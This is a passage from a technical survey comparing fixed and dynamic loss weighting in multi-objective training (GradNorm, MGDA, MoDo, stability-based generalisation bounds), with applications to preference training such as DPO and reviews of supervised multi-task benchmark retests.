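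Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the gradients are bounded and the step sizes have a finite sum. Under the same conditions the weights must also converge, since the total change in their logarithms is finite. The shrinking step sizes force this convergence, so it doesn't show that the weights have reached a good trade-off. In a run on mathematics problems, the weight on conciseness quickly fell from 1/3 to about 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept rising.

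### Weights that settle and weights that keep moving

If a method's weights soon level off, most of its benefit may come from finding good weights, and a developer could then hold them constant. Chen and colleagues tested this by averaging GradNorm's weights over a training run and retraining from scratch with those averages as fixed weights. The table shows the test errors of two networks on indoor scenes (lower is better).

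| Network | Weights | Depth | Room keypoints | Surface normals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Equal | 0.658 | 8.39 | 0.155 |
| VGG | Fixed at GradNorm's averages | 0.638 | 7.69 | 0.137 |
| VGG | GradNorm | 0.629 | 7.73 | 0.139 |
| ResNet | Equal | 0.697 | 7.80 | 0.172 |
| ResNet | Fixed at GradNorm's averages | 0.695 | 7.63 | 0.156 |
| ResNet | GradNorm | 0.663 | 7.32 | 0.155 |

For the VGG network, weights fixed at GradNorm's averages did about as well as weights that changed during training. For the ResNet, the fixed weights matched GradNorm on surface normals but kept only part of the gain on keypoints and almost none on depth, so changing the weights during training seems to have helped. Chen and colleagues also trained 100 VGG networks with random fixed weights for a shortened run. None beat GradNorm, and errors tended to be higher the further the weights were from GradNorm's averages.

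When fixed weights reproduce the result of dynamic weighting, findings about how fixed weights generalise should largely apply, although the training data helped choose the weights. Dynamic weights that settle to constant values don't always give the same result when fixed from the start. For example, smooth Tchebycheff weights can be constant at a point on a non-convex part of the Pareto front, but a new run with those weights fixed would move away from that point.

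If the weights keep changing, the final model may not minimise any single weighted sum, and its behaviour can depend on when training stops. For example, a Safe RLHF run with an oscillating multiplier could end when the model is overcautious or when it is unsafe. Comparing a dynamic method only with equal weights can't show whether any gain comes from finding better weights or from changing them during training. Lu and colleagues' main comparison has a similar limitation, since it includes no run with weights fixed at the averages their algorithm found.

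## Generalisation bounds for fixed and dynamic weights

Convergence theorems describe how an algorithm affects its training losses. The most detailed comparison of fixed and dynamic weights on new data is *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (Chen et al., 2023), which divides population risk into training error and generalisation gap. Chen and colleagues wanted to explain why dynamic weights often did no better than fixed weights on test data, even though only dynamic weights adjust for conflicts between objectives. They suggest that following the conflict-avoiding direction closely may reduce accuracy on new data. Their theory covers supervised learning, so how far it applies to preference training depends on which of its assumptions DPO losses meet.

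### A risk measured in gradients

The population risk here is the length of the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients, computed over the whole data distribution. This is the length of the update MGDA would make with those gradients. The training error is the same quantity computed on the $n$ training examples, and the gap $R_{\text{gen}}$ is the difference between the two.

Chen and colleagues chose a gradient-based measure because neural network training can only be expected to reach a Pareto stationary point. If the losses are strongly convex (they curve upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola), every Pareto stationary point is also Pareto optimal. If they are only convex, no other model is better than a Pareto stationary one on every objective at once.

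This measure of risk has a serious weakness for preference training. It can never exceed the length of the shortest gradient, because all the weight could go to the objective with that gradient. A model that has almost finished learning to be helpful therefore has a low risk, however harmful its answers are. Even the reference policy, before any preference training, has zero risk on a pair with opposite labels.

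Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference between this risk and the losses in an experiment where they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with three loss functions as objectives. MGDA had a lower estimated population risk than fixed weights (0.0013 compared with 0.0021) but a higher cross-entropy loss (0.364 compared with 0.307). They attribute MGDA's low risk to its good result on the Huber loss, which has the smallest scale of the three.

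### Minibatch bias and double sampling

Training computes gradients on small random batches, which affects fixed and dynamic weights differently. Suppose a model has one parameter, its helpfulness gradient is 1 on every batch, and its harmlessness gradient is 3 on half the batches and −1 on the other half. Both gradients average 1, so MGDA's update on the full data would be 1.

| Batch gradients | Update with equal weights | MGDA update |
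|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 |

Equal weights give the right update on average. MGDA's average update is half as long as it should be, because its weights depend on the same noisy gradients they multiply. Larger batches or averages over several steps reduce this bias.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, multi-objective gradient with double sampling (MoDo), changes the weights gradually and removes the bias from each change. Let $G$ be the matrix whose columns are the objectives' gradients. MGDA minimises $\|Gw\|^2$, and half the gradient of this expression with respect to the weights is $G^\top Gw$. Estimating $G^\top G$ from one batch multiplies the noise by itself. In the example, the square of the harmlessness gradient is 9 or 1, which averages 5 instead of 1. MoDo draws two independent samples, with gradients $G_1$ and $G_2$, and multiplies one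 by the other. The possible products are then 9, −3, −3 and 1, which average 1 as they should. Each step makes two updates:

$$w\leftarrow\Pi\big(w-\gamma\,(G_1^\top G_2+\rho I)\,w\big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\tfrac{1}{2}(G_1+G_2)\,w.$$

Here $\Pi$ moves the weights to the nearest valid set, $\rho\ge0$ is the strength of an optional pull towards equal weights, $\alpha$ is the model's step size, and $\gamma$ is the weights' step size. If $\gamma=0$, the weights never change, and MoDo is ordinary training with fixed weights. If $\gamma$ is large, the weights follow MGDA's.

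Chen and colleagues tested MoDo with different values of $\gamma$ on the steep-valley problem from the CAGrad paper. With $\gamma=0$, two of three runs got stuck in the valley. With $\gamma=10^{-12}$, the model crossed it slowly and ended at the minimum of the average training loss. With $\gamma=0.01$, MoDo behaved like MGDA and stopped when it reached the Pareto front of the training losses. One of the points where it stopped did poorly on the population losses. With $\gamma=10^{-4}$, the model crossed the valley quickly and stopped closer to the minimum of the average training loss than it did with $\gamma=0.01$.

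The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a related algorithm, SDMGrad, which also samples independently but keeps the update near a target direction, such as the average gradient. SDMGrad differs from MoDo in roughly the same way that CAGrad differs from MGDA.

### Replacing one training example

To bound the generalisation gap, Chen and colleagues ask how much the trained model would change if one training example were different. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two datasets of $n$ examples that differ in one example, and let $A(S)$ be the model that training on $S$ produces. Uniform stability is the largest possible value of

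$$\epsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_A\big\|G_z(A(S))-G_z(A(S'))\big\|_F^2$$

over all such pairs of datasets and all test examples $z$. The matrix $G_z$ contains every objective's gradient on $z$, the expectation is over the random choices during training, and the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

A stable algorithm has a small gap for the following reason. The gap arises because the model has seen its training examples and has not seen new ones. Replace one training example with a fresh one and train again. The original example is now unseen, but if the model has hardly changed, its gradients on that example have hardly changed either. The model must therefore have been treating the example much as it would treat a new one. Doing this for each of the $n$ examples leads to

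$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{gen}}]\le4\epsilon+\sqrt{V/n},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the gradients across examples. The second term is ordinary sampling noise.

Chen and colleagues then bound $\epsilon$ with a simple count. If training makes $T$ random draws, the probability that it ever draws the replaced example is at most $T/n$. If it never does, the two runs are identical. If it does, the proof assumes the worst, which is a squared difference of $4G_{\max}^2$ when the gradient matrices have a root-mean-square length of at most $G_{\max}$. So

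$$\epsilon^2\le4G_{\max}^2\,\frac{T}{n},$$

and the gap is at most of order $(T/n)^{1/2}$. This count doesn't involve the weights at all, so non-convex losses have the same bound under fixed weights and MoDo.

For strongly convex losses, the proof can give a tighter bound by tracking what happens after training draws the replaced example. With the earlier losses $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$ and fixed weights $w$ and $1-w$, every step moves $\theta$ towards $1-w$ and multiplies the distance between two runs by $1-2\alpha$, so the effect of a different example fades. With dynamic weights, the example can also change the weights. If one run ends up with $w=0.5$ and the other with $w=0.6$, they move towards 0.5 and 0.4 respectively, and the difference remains. Chen and colleagues can recover the tighter bound only by keeping $\gamma$ small enough that the weights in the two runs stay close.

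### The three-way trade-off

The third quantity in the trade-off is the conflict-avoiding distance, the squared length of the average difference between the algorithm's update and the update MGDA would make on the full training data. Leaving out constants and setting $\rho=0$, the bounds for MoDo with non-convex losses are:

| Quantity | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Training error | $(\alpha T)^{-1/2}+\alpha^{1/2}+\gamma^{1/2}$ |
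| Generalisation gap | $(T/n)^{1/2}$ |
| Conflict-avoiding distance, averaged over steps | $(\gamma T)^{-1}+(\alpha/\gamma)^{1/2}+\gamma$ |

Training for longer reduces the first bound and raises the second, as it does with a single objective. Only dynamic weights require a choice of $\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ raises the bound on training error, but the distance bound goes to zero only if $\gamma$ is much larger than $\alpha$, so that the weights change faster than the model does.

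If the updates' distance to the conflict-avoiding direction doesn't matter, $\alpha=\gamma=T^{-1/2}$ and $T=n^{2/3}$ give a population risk of order $n^{-1/6}$, the same rate as fixed weights. To make the updates converge to that direction, Chen and colleagues use $\alpha=T^{-1/2}$, $\gamma=T^{-1/4}$ and $T=n^{4/5}$, which give a risk and a distance that are both of order $n^{-1/10}$. If $\gamma$ were only slightly larger than $\alpha$, the distance would shrink more slowly and the risk would stay closer to $n^{-1/6}$.

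For strongly convex losses, fixed weights have a guaranteed risk of $n^{-1/2}$. MoDo has the same guarantee if $\gamma$ is at most of order $1/T$. With a larger $\gamma$, only the non-convex gap bound applies, and the guaranteed risk is again $n^{-1/6}$. The table shows the rates for a million training examples, with all constants set to 1.

| Losses | Weights | Steps | Risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
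| Non-convex | Fixed | 10,000 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 0.1 |
| Non-convex | MoDo, $\gamma=\alpha$ | 10,000 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 0.1 |
| Non-convex | MoDo, converging to MGDA's direction | 63,000 | $n^{-1/10}$ | 0.25 |
| Strongly convex | Fixed | $10^{12}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.001 |
| Strongly convex | MoDo, $\gamma$ of order $1/T$ | $10^{12}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.001 |
| Strongly convex | MoDo, larger $\gamma$ | 10,000 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 0.1 |

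Halving the bound requires 4 times as many examples if the bound shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, 64 times as many at $n^{-1/6}$ and 1,024 times as many at $n^{-1/10}$.

The trillion steps come from Chen and colleagues' choice of $T=n^2$, which would mean a million passes over a million examples. For strongly convex losses, their bounds also allow a much shorter run of about $n\ln n$ steps with $\alpha=1/n$, or roughly 14 passes. But MoDo's training-error bound then includes a term of order $\gamma T$, which has to be as small as $n^{-1/2}$. Each step changes the weights by at most a constant times $\gamma$, so they could move by only about 0.001 over the whole run. MoDo then has the same guarantee as fixed weights because its weights barely move.

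Chen and colleagues' experiments mostly match the predictions. In a strongly convex simulation, raising $\gamma$ increased the training error, the gap and the population risk, and brought the updates closer to the conflict-avoiding direction. On the handwritten digits, raising $\gamma$ increased the training error and the population risk, and longer training widened the gap.

### How much of the penalty comes from the proofs

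Almost all these results are upper bounds, and a worse upper bound for one method doesn't prove that the method does worse. Chen and colleagues also prove lower bounds on stability. For non-convex losses, they use a sine function, shifted slightly for one example, to construct a problem on which $\epsilon^2$ is of order $T/n$. Both objectives in this problem are the same function, so changing the weights has no effect. The construction therefore shows that the stability bound is tight for both fixed and dynamic weights, but it can't show a difference between them. A lower bound on stability also doesn't give a lower bound on the gap, because stability only bounds the gap from above.

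In simple strongly convex problems, there is no penalty for a large $\gamma$. Suppose the losses on example $z$ are $(\theta-a_z)^2$ and $(\theta-b_z)^2$. For every $\theta$, the training and population gradients of the first objective differ by twice the error in the sample average of $a_z$, and those of the second by twice the error for $b_z$. The gap is therefore of order $n^{-1/2}$ for every algorithm. Full-batch MGDA moves to the nearest point of the training Pareto front and stops there, with a population risk that is also at most of order $n^{-1/2}$. With a million examples and a standard deviation of 1 for both $a_z$ and $b_z$, that is about 0.002. The $n^{-1/6}$ guarantee for a large $\gamma$ is far too loose here, although Chen and colleagues' simulation shows that $\gamma$ can affect the gap in other problems.

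Newer work also weakens the case for a penalty with non-convex losses. *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (Chen, 2026) revisits two other versions of MGDA from the 2023 analysis. Stochastic multi-gradient descent (SMG) uses larger and larger batches, and MoCo averages each objective's gradients over recent steps before computing the weights. The earlier proof compared the noisy update with the full-data update, and in the worst case their difference grows with the square root of the gradient noise. The new proof compares only their lengths, which can't differ by more than the noise. For SMG, this improves the bound on the squared training error from about $T^{-1/4}$ to about $T^{-1}$. For a version of MoCo that solves for MGDA's weights exactly at each step, the bound improves from $T^{-1/8}$ to $T^{-1/2}$, the same rate as for a single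 objective trained with momentum.

Chen's 2026 paper has no generalisation bound, but its MoCo result can be combined with the stability argument because MoCo's output also depends only on the examples it draws. With $T=n^{2/3}$, the training error and the generalisation gap are both of order $T^{-1/4}=n^{-1/6}$. If the gradients are bounded, the conflict-avoiding distance falls at the same rate. For a million examples, all three bounds are about 0.1, compared with 0.25 for MoDo when it also converges to MGDA's direction. By these bounds, MoCo can follow that direction and still match the rate for fixed weights.

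The 2023 analysis gives SMG a gap of order $(T/n)^{1/2}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. But SMG's batches grow, and the probability of drawing a particular example depends on the total number of draws. If the batch size grows in proportion to the step number, that total is of order $T^2$, and the stability argument supports only a gap of order $T/n^{1/2}$. Balancing this against the new training error of $T^{-1/2}$ gives $T=n^{1/3}$ and a risk of $n^{-1/6}$, the same as for MoCo and fixed weights.

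In *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update*, Huang and Chen (2026) examine when batch noise distorts MGDA's direction most. With two objectives, the difficult case is when the two gradients nearly coincide, because a little noise can then swing the weights from one objective to the other, even though almost any weights would give nearly the same update. Their method uses fixed weights when half the squared distance between the gradients is below a threshold, and MGDA's weights otherwise. It has the same faster rate as SMG, and for two objectives they also bound the conflict-avoiding distance at every step. Overlapping preference objectives, such as honesty and truthfulness, might often produce nearly coinciding gradients, but Huang and Chen tested their method on image classification.

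### One pass over a preference dataset

In ordinary training, a full pass with one example per step has $T=n$, so the factor $(T/n)^{1/2}$ equals 1 and the bound on the gap no longer falls as the dataset grows. The constants make the bound uninformative well before the end of a full pass. Its main term is $8G_{\max}(T/n)^{1/2}$, but the population risk can't be larger than $G_{\max}$, so the bound can be informative only if $T$ is below $n/64$, or 15,625 draws from a million examples. With batches of 64, training would reach that limit after 244 steps, while a full pass takes 15,625 steps.

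Even at the 10,000 steps in the table, the main term is $0.8G_{\max}$. The proof counts one draw per step, but MoDo makes two, and counting both raises the main term to about $1.13G_{\max}$. The table therefore shows how fast the bounds fall as the dataset grows, but its values don't estimate the gap in a real training run.

The next question is whether DPO losses satisfy the assumptions. The answer is different for a tabular policy and a neural network.

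| Assumption | DPO with a tabular policy | DPO with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| The loss has a lower limit | Yes, zero | Yes, zero |
| Gradients have limited length | Yes, at most $\sqrt2\,\beta$ per pair | Not for all parameter values |
| Gradients change at a limited rate | Yes | Not for all parameter values |
| The loss is strongly convex | No | No |

DPO with a tabular policy fails strong convexity for two reasons. Adding the same number to every logit for a prompt leaves the policy unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction. The loss also flattens out as the policy becomes more certain of the correct order. A penalty on the squared logits would make it strongly convex, but developers usually train neural networks, for which such a penalty is not enough. The $n^{-1/2}$ rate for fixed weights therefore doesn't apply to normal DPO training. That leaves the non-convex rates,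 for which the two families have the same bounds unless MoDo also has to follow MGDA's direction. For a neural network, the assumptions about gradients might still hold along the path that training takes. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, later work drops the bounded-gradient assumption and requires less smoothness, but it proves convergence on the training losses, not generalisation.

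The theorems also assume independent examples, each with a loss for every objective. PKU-SafeRLHF comes close, because its dual-preference pairs are labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness. HH-RLHF has separate pairs for the two objectives, so each example would have to combine one pair of each kind, which would limit $n$ to the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. In UltraFeedback, up to six pairs come from the same four responses, so they aren't independent. It is more cautious to set $n$ to the number of prompts, about 64,000, which makes $n^{-1/6}$ 0.16. The theorems don't cover reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates new training responses as it changes.

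Even where the assumptions hold, a low population risk means only that no small change to the parameters would substantially reduce all the DPO losses on new pairs at once. It doesn't guarantee a high win rate.

### Bounds that hold for every algorithm

An older approach ignores the training algorithm and bounds the gap for every model in a class at once. Súkeník and Lampert (2022), in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, start from an ordinary generalisation bound for each objective and combine them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every set of weights $w$ and every model $\theta$:

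$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta)\le\hat{\mathcal{L}}_w(\theta)+2b\,\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S+3bD\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_w$ is the weighted sum of the population losses, and $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_w$ is the weighted sum of the training losses. The constant $b$ limits how fast the weighted loss can change with the model's output, $D$ is the range of the data and outputs, and $m$ is the number of objectives. The Rademacher complexity $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S$ measures how well the best model in the class can match random labels of $+1$ and $-1$ on the training inputs, so a class that can fit any labels has a high complexity and a useless bound.

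Since the bound holds for all weights simultaneously, an algorithm can choose its weights by looking at the training losses without weakening the guarantee. When weights are tuned on a validation set, by contrast, the guarantee weakens with each new candidate. An earlier bound by Cortes and colleagues (2020), which Súkeník and Lampert restate for comparison, also weakens as the set of possible weights grows. If any weights are allowed, its last term grows with the square root of the number of objectives, while the corresponding term in the newer bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. For a million examples and $\delta=0.05$, the newer bound's square-root factor is 0.0015 with two objectives and 0.0017 with ten.

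A bound like this can't explain any difference between fixed and dynamic weights, because it is the same for every model in the class. It also doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' stability analysis, which accounts for the number of steps and the step sizes. For a language model with billions of parameters, the Rademacher term is probably too large for the bound to be useful unless something else restricts the policies that training can reach.

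Súkeník and Lampert's second result is that if a model minimises the weighted training loss for some $w$, its weighted population loss is close to the lowest possible for the same $w$. Fixed weights therefore come with a guarantee for the trade-off the developer chose, provided training finds the minimum. The general guarantee is much weaker for a model that is only Pareto optimal on the training data, which is the most MGDA can offer. Compared with any model that is Pareto optimal on the population, such a model is not much worse on at least one objective, but it may be much worse on all the others.

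Súkeník and Lampert's theorems on the whole Pareto front have the same asymmetry. For every truly Pareto optimal model, some model on the training data's front is nearly as good on every objective, but a model on the training front may be far from every truly Pareto optimal one. They prove the second point with a classification problem in which the labels are coin flips and the objectives are low error and few jumps between the two predicted classes. No classifier can have a true error below 50%, so the best classifier always gives the same answer. On the training data, however, every additional jump allows a better fit, so complicated classifiers look like reasonable compromises between the two objectives.

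Something similar could happen with preference data if the labels for one objective are mostly noise. A policy could give up some helpfulness to fit random honesty labels. This would look like a real trade-off in the training losses, but the policy would just be worse on new prompts. Súkeník and Lampert rule this out if every possible ratio of losses occurs somewhere on the true front. They don't expect real problems to meet this condition, and it fails if any loss can't get close to zero, as is the case for DPO losses when annotators disagree.

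Wegel, So and colleagues (2025), in *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, ask how much data any algorithm needs to learn all the trade-offs. For $K$ yes-or-no classification tasks, the number of labelled examples needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best error for every set of weights is of order

$$\frac{Kd}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of models, a measure of its complexity. This is a lower bound as well as an upper bound. It holds even if the algorithm already knows the best classifier for each separate task and has unlimited unlabelled data. Choosing adaptively which task to sample from doesn't help either.

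Adaptive sampling can help with the narrower goal of minimising the largest loss. *Group DRO* has that goal, and *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) uses a similar multiplicative rule, Hedge, to learn from several distributions at once. Wegel and colleagues contrast this case with their own, in which the learner has to cover every trade-off. Minimising the largest loss is one of the few cases where theory favours changing the emphasis during learning. But the advantage comes from collecting new examples where the model is doing worst, which a dynamic method does not do when it changes the weights on a finished preference dataset.

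The lower bound also applies only to losses that count errors. For some other losses, including squared error and cross-entropy, Wegel and colleagues show that the number of labels needed can depend only on the simpler models that solve each task separately. The larger class needed for good trade-offs increases only the need for unlabelled data. Their algorithm learns each task from its labelled examples, uses the results to label the unlabelled examples, and then trains the combined model on those. The DPO loss is a cross-entropy on the annotators' choices, so the same approach might work for it. A developer could train a separate preference model for each objective and use these models to label many new pairs, which would make better use of labels under any weighting scheme.

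### Bounds for preference losses

Learning theory for preference data has begun to appear, but it addresses questions other than fixed and dynamic weighting. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a finite-sample bound for DPO with a single set of preferences. It clips the quantities inside the logistic loss so that the loss is bounded. The bound has three parts: the error from the network's limited capacity, a "triangle-curl" term for cyclic preferences among three responses, and an estimation error based on Rademacher complexity. A larger network reduces the capacity error but can increase the estimation error. If training stops short of the minimum, the bound also includes the remaining optimisation error.

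*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) bounds the number of comparisons needed to recover a multi-objective reward when each component is a linear function of known features. The error falls as the number of comparisons grows and rises polynomially with the number of features. The result applies to estimating the rewards, which happens before any algorithm weights them in training.

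No published bound seems to compare fixed and dynamic weights on DPO losses or learned rewards. Applying Súkeník and Lampert's theorem to clipped DPO losses, one for each objective, would give a bound for multi-objective DPO, but the bound would be the same for fixed and dynamic weights. A bound that distinguishes them would have to depend on the training process, as the stability analysis does, and still be informative after a full pass over the data.

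## Supervised multi-task comparisons

No bound separates fixed from dynamic weights, so the comparison has to rest on experiments. The most controlled ones come from supervised multi-task learning, where one network learns several prediction tasks. Papers that introduced a dynamic method typically reported a gain over equal weights. In 2022, two groups reran such comparisons with better-tuned baselines, and most of the gains disappeared. None of the experiments in this section uses preference data, and all are supervised except one robot-control benchmark.

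### Translation with a sweep of fixed weights

Xin and colleagues trained transformers to translate from English into two languages at once. One was always French (41 million training examples), and the other was Chinese (26 million), German (4.5 million) or Romanian (610,000). They used a small model, with three encoder and three decoder layers, so that the languages would compete for capacity, which is the problem the dynamic methods are meant to solve.

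Xin and colleagues applied fixed weights by varying the share of French examples in each batch from 10% to 90%. They compared this sweep with MGDA, GradNorm, PCGrad, impartial multi-task learning (IMTL) and random loss weighting. IMTL uses an update that makes the same angle with every task's gradient. Random loss weighting draws new weights at every step, regardless of the model's state. They tuned the learning rate for every method and, within each language pair, trained all models with the same batch size and number of steps.

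With Chinese or German as the second language, the fixed-weight models formed a front, and every dynamic method fell on it, both in training and on test data. A suitable fixed mixture could therefore have matched any of the dynamic models. One reason is that the dynamic weights barely moved in most runs, so the methods behaved much like fixed weighting. The result shows that these methods didn't help on these tasks, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the weights change a lot.

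The dynamic methods were also slower, because computing a gradient for each language cut training speed from about 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. Xin and colleagues instead used the extra time to train a model four times as deep with fixed weights, at 5.5 steps per second, and its Pareto front was better everywhere.

### Romanian and the small-task problem

In the Romanian runs, the training losses still formed a front, and each dynamic method fell on it, but there was no trade-off on test data. Fixed weights near (0.3, 0.7) were best for both languages. The dynamic methods stayed near equal weights and did significantly worse.

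Xin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Romanian has so few examples that test performance depends mainly on how strongly training is regularised on that task, and lowering the task's weight is one way to regularise it. (This assumes the 0.3 is the Romanian share, which fits the order in which they name the languages.) The explanation is plausible because training repeats the Romanian data so often. If the batch size of 1,024 counts sentence pairs, a full run with equal weights passes over the Romanian data about 330 times and the French data 5 times. A 30% share reduces the Romanian passes to about 200. None of the five dynamic methods uses validation data to set its weights, so none can detect when a task's training loss is still falling but its performance on new sentences has stopped improving.

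Preference datasets are rarely this imbalanced. HH-RLHF has 2.7 helpfulness comparisons for every harmlessness comparison, whereas the French dataset is 67 times the size of the Romanian one. With equal sampling, one pass over the helpfulness comparisons would mean 2.7 passes over the harmlessness comparisons, so any similar effect would probably be much weaker.

Later papers have sometimes overstated the finding. In introducing their three-way trade-off, Chen and colleagues write that Xin and colleagues showed that MGDA and fixed weights have similar training errors and differ mainly in generalisation. The translation experiments don't support that as a general statement. For Chinese and German, training and test results agreed. For Romanian, the methods reached different points along the same front, with different training losses, and the poor test results occurred with near-equal weights.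 Fixed weights of 0.5 each would presumably have done about as badly.

Xin and colleagues found that dynamic methods had worse test results than fixed weights on CityScapes, a street-scene dataset. Fixed weights formed the whole test front, and the other methods fell well short of it. This is evidence against the dynamic methods on that benchmark, but it doesn't show that they reached the same training losses as fixed weights.

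### How tuning can produce a gain

Many papers tune the learning rate on a coarse grid, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Xin and colleagues simulated nine such grids, each shifted slightly from the last, and recorded the best result from each. These results varied 6 to 7 times as much as reruns of the same configuration with different random seeds. Error bars from repeated seeds can therefore make a gain look reliable when the baseline just had an unlucky grid.

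Published results on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, vary widely between papers, even for the same method. With the dataset's 40 attributes treated as separate tasks, average errors ranged from 8.71% to 9.99% for fixed weights and from 8.25% to 10.82% for MGDA. In Xin and colleagues' own runs, the test errors were 9.23% for fixed weights and 9.53% for MGDA, a smaller gap than the spread between papers for either method. Reporting validation instead of test results lowered the fixed-weight error to 8.73%, which is enough to create an apparent improvement.

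How methods rank also depends on how their scores are averaged. On French and Chinese, MGDA was the best of three dynamic methods when French counted for 90% of the score, but GradNorm and PCGrad beat it when the languages counted equally. None of the three beat the best fixed mixture under any scoring weights. Rankings based on a single average of helpfulness and harmlessness could depend on the weights in the same way.

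### Equal weights with regularisation

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) argued for an even simpler baseline in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*. They gave every task a weight of 1 and used standard techniques such as dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), penalties on large parameters and early stopping. They compared this with MGDA, IMTL, PCGrad, random weights and GradDrop, which randomly masks gradient entries whose signs disagree between tasks.

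No method consistently beat equal weights on overlapping handwritten digits, CelebA or CityScapes. The same was true on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks trained by reinforcement learning, although earlier papers had reported a clear advantage for PCGrad there. Kurin and colleagues removed that advantage by normalising rewards more consistently, storing more past experience and penalising large policy parameters. With 50 robot tasks, one run took about 15 hours with equal weights and more than a week with PCGrad, MGDA or GradDrop. On CelebA, PCGrad was about 35 times slower per epoch.

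These results rest mostly on overlapping confidence intervals, which are weaker evidence than they may sound. The CelebA comparison used three runs per method, so it could miss a modest difference. The CityScapes comparison used the best model for each metric separately, so a method's segmentation and depth scores could come from different points in training. This is fair to all the methods, but it hides the trade-off a developer faces when deploying one model.

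Kurin and colleagues also suggest that earlier papers found gains because dynamic methods act partly as regularisers. When they removed all explicit regularisation on CelebA, equal weights soon overfitted, while the dynamic methods overfitted later, much as equal weights did with a parameter penalty. With early stopping alone, equal weights performed as well as the other methods.

Kurin and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. First, some dynamic methods, including MGDA and PCGrad, can stop at points where the average loss could still fall. To test whether this happens in practice, they measured the length of the summed gradient during training. Late in training, it was longest for MGDA and IMTL, which also had higher training losses than equal weights. Second, noisy updates may steer training towards flatter minima, where the model overfits less. They also found that masking gradient entries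 without regard to their signs gave almost the same results as GradDrop, which casts doubt on the idea that GradDrop helps by removing conflict.

The two 2022 papers disagree about whether dynamic methods regularise effectively. Xin and colleagues doubt that they do, because these methods did worst on Romanian, where regularisation mattered most. Both papers could be right, because stopping before the average loss is minimised limits training on every task, whereas the translation model needed less training on one particular task.

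The two groups also draw different conclusions about equal weights. Xin and colleagues find that the best weights are often unequal, and that balancing the losses on CityScapes is crucial. Kurin and colleagues compared equal weights with dynamic methods but not with a sweep of other fixed weights, so their results don't show that equal weights are the best fixed choice. Kurin and colleagues regard the two papers as complementary, since tuning the weights can itself improve generalisation.

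If the regularisation argument carries over to preference training, comparing methods at a single value of $\beta$ and a single training length could mislead. A dynamic method might win only because it moves the policy less, in which case fixed weights with a larger $\beta$ or fewer steps might do just as well. This is an extrapolation, but it is easy to test.

### Benchmarks for MGDA and MoDo

Chen and colleagues tested their theory of the three-way trade-off on three image benchmarks. Office-31 and Office-Home involve classifying objects in pictures from several sources, such as product photographs and clip art. NYU-v2 involves labelling indoor scenes, estimating depth and estimating surface orientation. The table shows the average percentage by which each method fell short of separate single-task models, so lower is better.

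| Dataset | Fixed weights | MGDA | MoDo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 2.56 ± 0.37 | 3.65 ± 0.64 | 2.26 ± 0.31 |
| Office-Home | 2.85 ± 1.08 | 5.29 ± 0.47 | 2.24 ± 0.48 |
| NYU-v2 | 3.98 ± 0.70 | 6.25 ± 0.38 | 3.21 ± 0.34 |

MGDA has the worst average on all three, but its results vary between tasks. On NYU-v2, it had the best surface estimates, with a mean angular error of 22.3 degrees compared with 23.8 for fixed weights, but its segmentation score was 46.4 compared with 52.0. On Office-Home, it lost more than five percentage points of accuracy on clip art but was slightly ahead on two of the other three sources.

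MoDo's lead over fixed weights is less convincing, because the differences are about as large as the reported variation between runs. MoDo also includes fixed weighting as a special case, so with good validation data it should do at least about as well. A sweep of fixed weights would have been a stronger comparison than the table's single fixed-weight result per dataset.

In the handwritten-digit experiment, MGDA had a lower gradient-based population risk than fixed weights because its training error was lower (0.0011 versus 0.0019). The estimated generalisation gap was 0.0002 for both.

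### Retests on harder problems

*Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025) is the most direct reply to the 2022 papers. Gama and Grassi argue that the earlier benchmarks were too easy to show what dynamic methods can do. On CityScapes, they started with the usual two tasks and made the problem harder in steps. Using a smaller encoder barely changed the comparison between equal weights and IMTL. IMTL's advantage appeared when they added a third task and grew when they raised the number of object classes from 7 to 19.

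They also tested whether fixed weights could match the dynamic methods on these harder problems. A grid search would have taken too much compute, so they took smoothed weights from the end of a dynamic run and trained a new model with those weights fixed. The table again shows the average shortfall against single-task models. In QM9, a chemistry dataset, the network predicts 11 properties of molecules.

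| Dataset | Equal weights | Fixed weights from a dynamic run | Best dynamic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: classify one, reconstruct the other | 8.95 | 3.25 | 2.14 |
| CityScapes, 3 tasks, 19 classes | 5.31 | −0.15 | −0.57 |
| QM9 | 135.7 | 53.66 | 53.62 |

Equal weights can do badly even after tuning, but good fixed weights recover nearly all of the gain. This weakens the conclusion of Kurin and colleagues and supports that of Xin and colleagues. As in the earlier GradNorm retraining experiment, much of the benefit seems to come from finding suitable weights. On all three datasets, the dynamic weights settled to roughly constant values later in training.

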